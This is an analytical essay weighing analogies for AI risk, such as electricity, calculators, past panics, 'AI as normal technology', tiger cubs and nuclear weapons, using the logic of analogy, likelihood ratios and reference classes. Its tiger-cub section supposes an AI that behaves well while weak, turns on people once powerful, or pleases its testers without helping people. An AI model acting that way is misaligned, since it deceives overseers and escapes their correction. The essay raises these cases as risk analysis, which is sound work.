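# Judging between reassuring and alarming analogies for AI

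## What analogies can show, and why their agreement might matter

Much of the argument over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on analogies. People who doubt that AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe compare it to electricity, pocket calculators, and older inventions that frightened the public but turned out to be harmless. Some say AI is a normal technology that will spread gradually and stay under human control, as others have. These comparisons form the reassuring cluster. They involve very different things but support the same conclusion, and sceptics treat this agreement as evidence beyond whatever each comparison provides alone.

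Their opponents compare AI to nuclear weapons, to young predators that are easy to handle until they grow up, and to the rise of humans, a new species that ended up deciding the fate of many others. These comparisons form the alarming cluster, and the people who use them make the same point about agreement. So each side has a consistent set of analogies, the two sets support opposite conclusions, and every analogy has a flaw that the other side can easily name.

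The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI, including "the new electricity", "just technology", nuclear weapons and the "next evolutionary stage or successor". According to the survey, an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a figure of speech, but it is less convincing when someone uses the analogy to support a forecast, since forecasts can be wrong. Analogies can also sway people whether or not they support a conclusion. The survey describes a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style policies. To find out whether an analogy supports a conclusion, someone has to write it out as an argument with premises that a critic could reject.

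### The parts of an analogical argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form, which runs to three lines:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

In an analogy, the source is the familiar case and the target is the case in question. Suppose someone is thinking of buying a used car, and a neighbour owns the same model. The neighbour's car is the source and the car for sale is the target. The known similarities are their make, year, engine and approximate mileage. The neighbour's car has run for five years without a major repair, and the buyer hopes the same will be true of the car for sale. There are also known differences, such as colour, and facts about the neighbour's car that the buyer cannot yet check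 in the other, such as whether anyone replaced the timing belt. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this last group the neutral analogy. It is easy to overlook because it is of little use to either advocates or critics, but it may be the largest group when the target is new.

An analogy can give a conclusion weaker or stronger support, and people often confuse the two. It may show only that an idea deserves investigation, or it may make the idea probable to some degree. Benjamin Franklin used an analogy in the first way. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and asked whether they would attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping the two kinds of support apart, since there is no reliable way to turn "worth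 looking into" into a number. The distinction matters for AI because researchers can test some of what an analogy suggests, but they cannot settle whether a technology will cause a catastrophe by risking one.

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge how strong an analogy is. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a probability of 0.9 that they agree in the next one. But nobody knows how to count properties ("same engine" could be one similarity or two hundred), and the person who draws up the list usually wants a particular result. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line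 segments to do so.

### When a difference is damaging

A better answer looks at how features are connected within the source. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required that the shared properties be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over, and that no essential part of that causal story be missing from the target. Paul Bartha's more recent theory of analogy loosens these conditions. It requires a clear connection in the source between the similarities and the further feature, which Bartha calls the prior association, and no critical disanalogy, meaning no difference that stops the same connection from holding in the target. Bartha (2020) writes in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that the key issue is whether the differences play an essential part in the prior association.

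Testing an analogy means stating why the source case turned out as it did, then asking whether that reason holds in the target case.

Suppose a mechanic explains that this kind of engine lasts if the owner changes the oil on schedule, and that the neighbour always has. The difference in colour is harmless because paint plays no part in the explanation, and twenty more differences like it would be harmless too. Now the seller mentions that the previous owner never changed the oil. By Mill's count this is one difference against a long list of similarities. But it removes the reason the neighbour's car lasted, so the neighbour's five good years are almost no evidence about the repairs the buyer would face. This is a damaging disanalogy. A disanalogy can also be damaging because the target contains something that works against the outcome. If the car for sale had once been flooded, the argument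 would fail even with a perfect record of oil changes.

Whether a difference between two cases weakens an analogy depends on which feature we want to infer. Paint colour might matter to someone inferring the price of a red car from the price of a grey one, since some buyers pay more for some colours. Bartha objects on these grounds that Hesse asked which properties of the source were essential without first fixing the conclusion. No analogy is good or bad in general, so electricity could turn out to be a sound guide to one question about AI and useless for another.

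Similarities can also weaken an argument from analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars. The argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars is colder and so more like Antarctica. Cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

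Bartha imagines the test as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate of an analogy and a polite but sceptical critic. This division of roles is useful because the advocate has to give the reason first. Until then, the critic can only say that the two things are different, which is true of any two things. Once the advocate has given the reason, "but AI is software" is an objection only if the critic can say which part of the reason depends on the source not being software.

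John Norton, a philosopher of science, stresses a limit of this test. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists analogies that failed: dark areas on the moon look like seas but hold no water, and whales resemble fish but have no gills. The most instructive case is heat. It flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, and physicists concluded that heat, like a fluid, is neither created nor destroyed. James Joule and others later showed that heat converts into work. In each case the source had a causal connection, so requiring one would not have exposed the mistake, but new knowledge of the target did. Norton concludes that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on particular facts about the two systems. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule but thinks criteria can still guide people. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise counts Hesse's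 analysis as a substantial advance, while noting that scientific analogies also rest on spatial and quantitative relations.

Both philosophers can be right, because the test is better at ruling out analogies than at confirming them. An analogy that fails should carry no weight on the question at hand. One that passes deserves consideration, but it may still be abandoned, as the heat fluid was, when somebody learns more about the target.

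### Agreement among flawed sources

Even if every comparison on both sides has flaws, they may be worth keeping, because several weak pieces of evidence can sometimes add up to strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among its commonsense guidelines that several analogies for one conclusion make the case stronger, and it describes how archaeologists combine moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence to reach firm conclusions. This is called triangulation, which means treating agreement among several imperfect lines of evidence as stronger support than any one of them gives.

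Suppose two people see a van drive away from an accident at dusk. One is short-sighted, and the other has good eyes but was a long way off. Both say the van was blue. Either could easily be mistaken, but it would be something of a coincidence if two unrelated errors led them to the same wrong colour. Now suppose two other people also say the van was blue, but neither got a proper look and both read the colour in the morning paper. They could both be wrong without any coincidence, because they would both have repeated the reporter's mistake.

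The two pairs contain the same number of testimonies but differ in how each person came to say "blue". In a cluster of analogies, the newspaper corresponds to a shared mistaken assumption that would make every analogy point the same way whatever the truth. Five comparisons that all assume AI will remain a passive tool, or all assume it will have aims of its own, may be no more independent than five people who read the same newspaper.

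The size of the effect is easier to see with a number. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Say that each of the first two witnesses would call the van "blue" 80 percent of the time if it was blue, and 20 percent of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio of that testimony is 80/20, or 4. To use it, multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

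If one van in five in the town is blue, the odds that the van was blue are 1 to 4 before anyone speaks. The first witness's report multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 4, a probability of 50 percent. The second witness's errors are unrelated to the first's, so the second report multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 4, or 80 percent. If the newspaper is as reliable as one witness, the first reader's report also raises the probability to 50 percent. But the second reader would have repeated the paper's colour whether it was right or wrong, so once the first reader has spoken, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent.

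Triangulation can combine weak analogies into a stronger argument, provided their weaknesses are unrelated. But an analogy with a damaging disanalogy has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it provides almost no evidence either way. Multiplying ten such ratios still gives about 1, so adding more refuted analogies doesn't strengthen the argument, even if they all agree.

Treating analogies as evidence is complicated because people may already know the facts behind them. Anyone forming a view about AI already knew most of the history of electricity, so in the strict version of this arithmetic that history should have gone into the starting odds, and mentioning it again should change nothing. Philosophers who work with probabilities have proposed several repairs. One lets analogies help set the starting odds. Another lets people revise those odds when an analogy makes them rethink old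 facts, without any rule for how far. On either view, the likelihood ratio for an analogy is a judgment expressed as a number, whereas someone could in principle measure the ratio for a witness. The numbers still help catch double counting, the most likely error in an argument from agreement.

### Reference classes and the outside view

An analogy argues from one case and depends on the reason for that case's outcome. A forecaster can instead ignore reasons and estimate the chance of an outcome from how a set of past cases, called a reference class, turned out. A forecast made this way is an outside view, while an inside view reasons from the details of the new case. In the method described in PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, the forecaster gathers a class of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and then places the new project in that distribution.

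In the McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working on a team that was developing a school curriculum. He asked a colleague named Seymour how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that about 40 percent had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He already knew about those teams, but he didn't connect them with his own until Kahneman asked. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace the general pattern to a tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads people to base forecasts on their plans and neglect the statistics of the past.

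The outside view owes much of its reputation to experiments with students. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. They also predicted a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

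Planning in more detail does not seem to make people's predictions less optimistic. In the Christmas-shopping study, from Buehler and Griffin (2003), *Planning, personality, and prediction*, one group described where, when and how they would do their shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, summarises the result in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also what they reported having done in the past. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite the 2003 research as evidence that a detailed plan can increase optimism, but note that breaking a task into parts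 has helped in some other experiments.

The homework experiments suggest that people can use their own record to correct an optimistic bias without getting better at predicting a particular assignment. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students who first recalled how they had done on similar work were still about a day too optimistic on average. The bias went away only among students who also worked out what date their record implied and described a plausible way they might end up finishing then. Their forecasts still missed by as many days as the others', but in both directions. A forecast copied straight from the record would have been far too pessimistic, because the students remembered typically finishing about a day before a deadline and finished this assignment earlier than that.

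Yudkowsky explains why the method works as well as it does for homework by comparing each assignment to another ball drawn from the same barrel. There are many earlier assignments, they resemble each other about as much as they resemble the next one, and much the same causes operate each time. A forecaster with past cases like these can ignore the details of the new one. Otherwise, the forecast depends mostly on which past cases the forecaster counts, and people choose differently. New technologies may or may not meet these conditions, and the studies of students are not evidence either way.

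People can therefore use a list such as electricity, calculators and old panics either as a set of analogies or as a reference class. If the items are analogies, each needs a reason that carries over to AI. A reference class doesn't need such reasons, but it must be a fair sample of the relevant past, including the cases that went badly. People who offer such a list seldom say which use they intend, and a critic who refutes one use may not have refuted the other.

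### The order of work

Judging between the two clusters works best in a certain order, because early mistakes carry through to the end. The first step is to state each comparison as an argument that explains why the source case turned out as it did. The second is to check that the two clusters answer the same question, since a comparison about how fast businesses adopt AI does not contradict one about whether people can keep control of it. The third is to discount each cluster for shared flaws and for selection effects, the distortions that arise when people pick cases for the conclusion they support. Anyone who weighs the clusters before making these discounts will count the same evidence several times.

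Choosing reference classes comes afterwards. This risks reference-class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class of past cases with one of its own and nothing settles the choice. It makes sense to weigh one cluster against the other only after this step. If the result is close, or depends heavily on somebody's starting odds, the remaining option is to look for discriminating predictions, which are observable outcomes that one cluster leads us to expect and the other does not.

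## The reassuring analogies and where each one fails

Someone who says "people were afraid of electricity too" hasn't explained why electricity turned out as it did, the premise that matters most. The usual remarks about calculators and old panics leave out the same kind of explanation. Including it makes each comparison easier to reject, and sometimes more convincing.

### Electricity

The electricity argument grew out of a puzzle about computers. In the 1980s American businesses were buying them in large numbers, yet productivity was growing slowly. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, had once been just as disappointing. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied David's history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The argument runs:

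1. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use and that leads people to invent other things around it.
2. Electricity took about forty years to show up in the productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.
3. Therefore AI will take decades to transform the economy, and people will have time to adapt.

Factories had to be rearranged to get the most from electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand within reach of the shafts. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive, which kept the old layout and its problems. The bigger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order that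 materials passed through them, on one floor, in a lighter building, and one department could stop for repairs without stopping the rest. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites two older estimates that help explain why unit drive gained more. Energy accounted for only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, while handling materials took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.

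The productivity gains came in the 1920s, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

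Redesign was only part of the explanation. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917. Mass immigration from Europe ended, so after 1920 industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. They treat this change in the labour market as a second, largely independent cause of the surge.

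Damron studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which owners saw no substantial gains until they changed the layout. Both may be right, since Damron's data begin more than twenty years after Edison's first generating station, and by then some owners had probably learned how to use motors well. But if electrifying already raised productivity, something other than a lack of gains was keeping the remaining factories from doing it.

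Damron's evidence points to three obstacles to adopting electricity. Factories that ran on water power switched more slowly than steam-powered ones, which suggests owners did not want to abandon equipment they had paid for. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Factories also switched more readily if they were within about 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant, because the grid was still limited.

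These obstacles affect how much weight to give the most serious weakness in the analogy, which is that a dynamo could not help anyone redesign a factory. AI can do some of the equivalent work, such as proposing a new way to organise an office and writing the software for it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) classifies generative AI with both the dynamo and the microscope, an invention that made research itself more efficient. If that is right, AI could shorten its own delay, which electricity could not do.

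How much shorter the delay would be depends on what people spent the time doing. As a rough formula:

new delay = (time spent working out the new design ÷ speed-up) + time spent on everything else

Suppose AI makes design work ten times faster. If factory owners spent thirty of the forty years working out what to do, the delay would fall to 3 + 10 = 13 years. If they spent only ten, it would fall to 1 + 30 = 31 years. The historians don't divide the real delay this way, but some of it came from serviceable old plants, scarce finance and a limited grid, which a better floor plan would not have changed.

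Defenders of the analogy say much the same about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that much of what an organisation knows exists only in people's heads, that mistakes are costly in fields such as medicine, and that privacy rules limit what a system can learn from. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, took a few hours to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but needed more than two decades because crashes during practice are dangerous. Baily and colleagues also note that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate into the economy.

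This reply is fairly persuasive, but it changes the basis of the argument. Few law firms own anything comparable to a factory's waterwheel, and AI reaches them over a network that already exists. If AI spreads slowly because of unwritten knowledge and regulation, the evidence will come from studying AI and the firms that use it. Electricity is mostly a reminder that such delays can last longer than enthusiasts expect. David's *Computer and Dynamo* also says the analogy "would have many limitations" if taken literally.

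The argument is also only about speed, so we can't use factory owners' slowness to rebuild to judge whether an AI system might act against the people who run it.

### Calculators

Cheap pocket calculators spread in the 1970s, and many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. Schools still teach it. People who worry that students, or whole professions, will hand their thinking over to AI often hear this story in reply:

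1. A calculator, like AI, does mental work that people used to do themselves.
2. Arithmetic survived because schools adapted. They kept teaching it by hand, decided when pupils could use the machine, and used some of the time saved for harder problems.
3. Therefore people will adapt to AI and keep the abilities that matter.

Unusually for this debate, researchers have tested part of the history. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled the results of 79 research reports in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*. In most grades, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils improved them. In fourth grade, however, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found that students' skills improved when they used calculators in tests as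 well as in lessons. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but there was no sign that calculators had hindered learning.

The reassuring history is mostly true, but the pupils in these studies were also getting ordinary lessons from a teacher who could tell them to put the calculator away. We can learn much less from these studies about children who always have a machine with them and nobody checking how they use it. The fourth-grade result suggests that even in school, a tool may do harm if children get it while they are still learning the skill it replaces.

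The calculator analogy fails because a calculator is a narrow tool that only does the sum somebody types in. Pupils still had to read the problem, work out which sum to do, and notice when the answer was absurd, so schools could shift their attention to those skills. An AI system can read the problem, choose the method, do the sum and explain the result. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to comparisons with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, but it is harder to say where they would go if machines took over that work as well.

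The best reply comes from *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. It divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the writing, but that was only about a third of the job, and Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing. He compares the programmer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. Earlier advances in programming also made each programmer far more productive, and employment in the field grew enormously because there was so much more code to write.

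This reply works as long as people remain better than AI at deciding and delivering. We can't learn from calculators how long that will be, because no calculator ever progressed from long division to choosing which problem to solve. Their history does show that a society can absorb a machine that beats everyone at one mental task and still teach that task, which is useful to know, especially for schools. But the worry is that a general tool may leave people no obvious next task to move to, and the history of calculators includes no such case. The analogy is even less useful for thinking about losing control, since a calculator does nothing until somebody presses a key.

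### Past panics

Coffee, printing and computers all alarmed serious people. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered the coffeehouses to close, then backed down within days. The German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 to defend copying by hand against the printing press. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Unemployment fell over the next few years. The argument from such cases runs:

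1. People warn about AI, as others once warned about coffee, printing and computers.
2. Those warnings came to nothing, because people tend to overrate the dangers of new things.
3. Therefore AI is probably less dangerous than people say.

The coffee analogy likens people who worry about AI to people who worried about coffee, but the technologies themselves need not be alike. Coffee is fairly harmless because of how caffeine acts on the body, regardless of what King Charles thought. He was mainly worried about political gossip in the coffeehouses, which makes the case an even worse guide to AI.

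Suppose people really do panic about harmless new technologies as often as dangerous ones, say 60 percent of the time in each case. A panic then has a likelihood ratio of 60/60, or 1, so the alarm about AI is not evidence of either danger or safety. Similarly, if a smoke alarm goes off at random, you can't tell from its ringing whether there is a fire.

A panic is evidence of safety only if people panic more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. A few false alarms can't establish that, but surveys of past alarms are a better source of evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander raises this sort of difficulty about the coffee example.

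The history of printing is also less comforting than the analogy suggests. Printers produced the polemics of the Reformation and many editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for witch-hunters. Trithemius worried, among other things, that monks would become idle and that paper would not last as long as parchment. People can misidentify the danger of a technology that still goes on to do serious damage.

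Narayanan's 2026 keynote gives a more careful version. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. The number of bank tellers also grew after cash machines arrived, because banks could afford to open more branches. Employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

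These examples are better than the coffee analogy because Narayanan gives a reason that could carry over to AI. When a task becomes cheaper, people want more of it, and someone still has to do the parts the machine can't. A critic can look for cases where this reason fails, such as a job a machine can do from start to finish, or a service people already have enough of. But the examples are about employment, so someone could accept all of them and still fear that AI will escape human control.

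Defenders can also strengthen the argument by comparing today's forecasts about AI with earlier ones, since AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. But these earlier forecasts were wrong about how soon machines would become capable, and that error is less reassuring now that machines are far more capable.

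### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is the most developed of the four comparisons. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will affect society through much the same steps as earlier technologies:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
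- **Innovation:** companies turn those methods into products.
- **Adoption:** a person or an organisation decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** its use spreads, and jobs, habits and institutions change around it.

The thesis contains several arguments, but as an analogy it comes to this:

1. AI, like electricity, computers and the internet, affects society mainly by passing through these steps.
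2. Those technologies changed society gradually and stayed under human control, because each step took time and gave people a chance to intervene.
3. Therefore AI will also change society gradually, and people can keep control of it.

The gap between invention and innovation is easy to miss when a model does well on a test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work is harder to measure. Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time may handle the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a company can use it for those. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on the usual benchmarks. Narayanan reports that his team tested models released over roughly two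 years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The thesis also addresses control, which the story of the dynamo does not. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry as a chain in which greater capabilities give AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure the systems do not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the chain earlier, by letting AI become more capable without giving it that much power. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan says a future in which AI systems own and run companies would already be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, whether or not the systems were aligned.

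It is less clear how far into the future the thesis applies, because its wording has changed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that their claims hold even if AI begins to improve its own capabilities, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling the framework "sort of a causal model" of how AI affects the economy and society. He said it is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

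The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the keynote also argues that self-improvement would not put everyone out of work. But in the 2025 statement the framework was supposed to cover self-improvement, while in the 2026 statement it may stop applying at that point, and a separate argument is needed.

This qualification is easy to overlook. Narayanan was the guest on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The episode description contrasts the idea of AI as an "alien mind" or new species with Narayanan's view that earlier technological revolutions were similar enough to give people a "road map" for handling this one. Even if he is right, that road map may not apply after a discontinuity, which is where many people who fear a catastrophe expect the trouble to start.

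The most damaging disanalogy also concerns self-improvement. Electricity spread slowly because thousands of factory owners each had to decide to use it and then rebuild. Dynamos didn't design better dynamos, but a company could use its own AI to develop the next version. It would need nobody else's decision and would have only itself to reorganise. The slow steps would still delay the AI's spread through the wider economy, but they might not slow its development inside the company.

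In reply, Narayanan says that recursive self-improvement could mean anything from automatically testing small changes to a model to replacing hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He argues that even the latter would not automatically produce a superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. For example, medical treatments need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence will predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

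These are good reasons to expect the benefits of AI to arrive slowly, but weaker reasons to expect the same of its harms. A company with a new drug has to wait for trials and a regulator, but a system that breaks into a computer network needs no approval. Defenders of the analogy can answer that attackers face obstacles too, including other people's AI. That may well be true, but it is a claim about computer security, which the slow spread of earlier technologies does little to support.

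In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the thesis more broadly. She finds significant flaws in the essay and suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That suspicion could be correct, but it has the same weakness as the argument from coffee, because it is about the people who hold the view rather than the view itself.

Others object to the word "normal". The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that the thesis allows for AI that gradually becomes able to replace people in much of their work over the next few decades, which most readers would not call normal. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters also rejects the word, treating it as, at the very least, a rhetorical choice. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world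 but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

They also say that their central claim is weak and that many readers find it almost tautological. The claim is that a long chain of causes connects what AI can do with what happens to society, and that people can intervene along the way. Its weakness makes it easier to defend but less useful as reassurance. Somebody who expects a catastrophe can agree that such a chain exists and still think that people will fail to intervene or intervene too late.

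The reassurance depends on stronger claims: that the later steps take decades, that outside limits hold even if AI improves itself, and that people refuse to give AI too much power. The last claim is partly a recommendation. Narayanan says that limiting AI's power will take hard work and politics, and that the outcome he hopes for is not guaranteed.

### What the four are said to show together

Sceptics who cite all four comparisons usually conclude, roughly, that AI will change things gradually, people will adapt as they have before, and today's fears will look exaggerated. The comparisons partly overlap as evidence, so they support that conclusion less strongly than four separate pieces of history would.

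Among the reassuring analogies, electricity and the normal-technology thesis overlap most. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that general-purpose technologies spread over "decades, not years", and their main worked example is David's history of electrification. Someone who cites electrification and then the thesis is largely using the same forty years of history twice. The thesis also adds evidence about reliability and an argument about power, which deserve to be considered separately.

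The calculator analogy doesn't depend on how factories adopted motors, but the lesson people draw from it is close to Narayanan's point about programmers. In both cases a machine takes over one part of the work and people concentrate on the rest, so both arguments weaken if AI learns to do the rest too.

The old panics are also separate, but they are evidence about how reliable frightened people are. At most, they justify giving less weight to alarm about AI. They don't add to whatever the comparisons with electricity or calculators show about the technology itself.

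That leaves perhaps three separate comparisons, each supporting a different part of the conclusion. The comparison with electricity is about how fast AI will spread, the one with calculators is about whether people will keep their skills, and the one with the panics is about whether to trust the people raising the alarm. The only substantial argument about keeping control of AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limiting its power, which depends much more on what people decide to do than on any likeness between AI and an older technology.

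## The alarming analogies, and whether both sides answer the same question

Most of the alarming analogies are about losing control of AI, which comparisons to electricity and calculators barely address. They also evoke frightening images, which can persuade people who have never heard the underlying argument. They need the same scrutiny as the reassuring analogies, starting with why each source case turned out as it did.

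### Young predators

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, but however well you treat it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Geoffrey Hinton uses a tiger cub instead, and told CBS News that imagining one is "the best way to understand it emotionally". According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the owner should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up.

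Written out, the argument is:

1. People train an AI system much as they might raise a cub, and it behaves well while it is weak.
2. Hand-raised predators sometimes attack their owners as adults, because a good upbringing leaves their inherited instincts in place and they are now strong enough to do serious harm.
3. Therefore an AI system may turn on people once it is powerful, even if it has behaved well until then.

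The tiger analogy applies easily to AI when it comes to strength, since a more capable system can do more damage. It is weakest on instincts. A tiger is dangerous because its ancestors lived by killing, and its owner didn't choose those instincts. AI developers choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can keep adjusting it until it behaves as they want. A dog may be a closer match. People bred wolves into dogs over thousands of years, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

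People who worry about AI reply that breeders can only select for what they notice. A tiger's coat looks bright orange to us, but deer are bad at telling orange from green, so being orange never made hunting much harder for tigers. Developers who test an AI system's behaviour may, like the deer, leave in place whatever their tests can't detect. Breeding can also go wrong when the goal is clear. Pug breeders got the flat faces they wanted, but also breathing problems they presumably didn't want.

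Optimists answer that training is much more precise than breeding. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, directly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It also seems to favour simple solutions, which makes strange hidden instincts less likely. But the simplest solution that passes the tests might still be the wrong one. A system that aims to please its testers could get the same marks as one that aims to help people.

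The cub is a good reminder that safe behaviour in a weak system does not guarantee safe behaviour in a strong one. We can't use it to estimate how often safe behaviour fails to persist as a system gets stronger, because that depends on how training works, and cubs don't develop through gradient descent. Hinton's word "emotionally" suggests that he may not intend the comparison to show more than that.

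### Nuclear weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take on the electricity comparison directly. They call it a useful entry point but think it plays down the threat to national security, and they find it more productive to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. The nuclear version runs roughly as follows:

1. AI, like nuclear technology, has peaceful uses, makes a country more powerful and could help people kill on a huge scale.
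2. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race and nearly to nuclear war, because no state felt safe letting a rival get ahead.
3. Therefore states will race to build advanced AI, and the race could end in catastrophe.

The analogy's main weakness is in its first premise. After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue about whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The two sides disagree in large part about whether AI could do comparable damage, so the analogy assumes something it needs to establish. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI could help terrorists create biological weapons or attack power grids and other infrastructure. That may be right, but it is a claim about biology and computer security that somebody could check without knowing any nuclear history. If it holds, the nuclear comparison adds a well-documented example of how rivalry can push governments into taking enormous risks.

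Critics usually mention other differences. AI is software, private companies build most of it, and it is harder to detect than a uranium plant. These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear-style inspections would work for AI, but they don't make AI safer. If anything, they suggest that governments would find AI harder to contain.

The nuclear record is also partly reassuring. The Cuban Missile Crisis came close to war, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Hendrycks and colleagues give part of the credit to deterrence. Others might give luck more credit, and one history is not enough to tell who is right.

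They also cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark and conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. This example is the coffee argument in reverse, and it is no better as evidence about AI.

The nuclear comparison has received more scholarly attention than the others. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and found that many of their uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Some works borrow concepts. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it.

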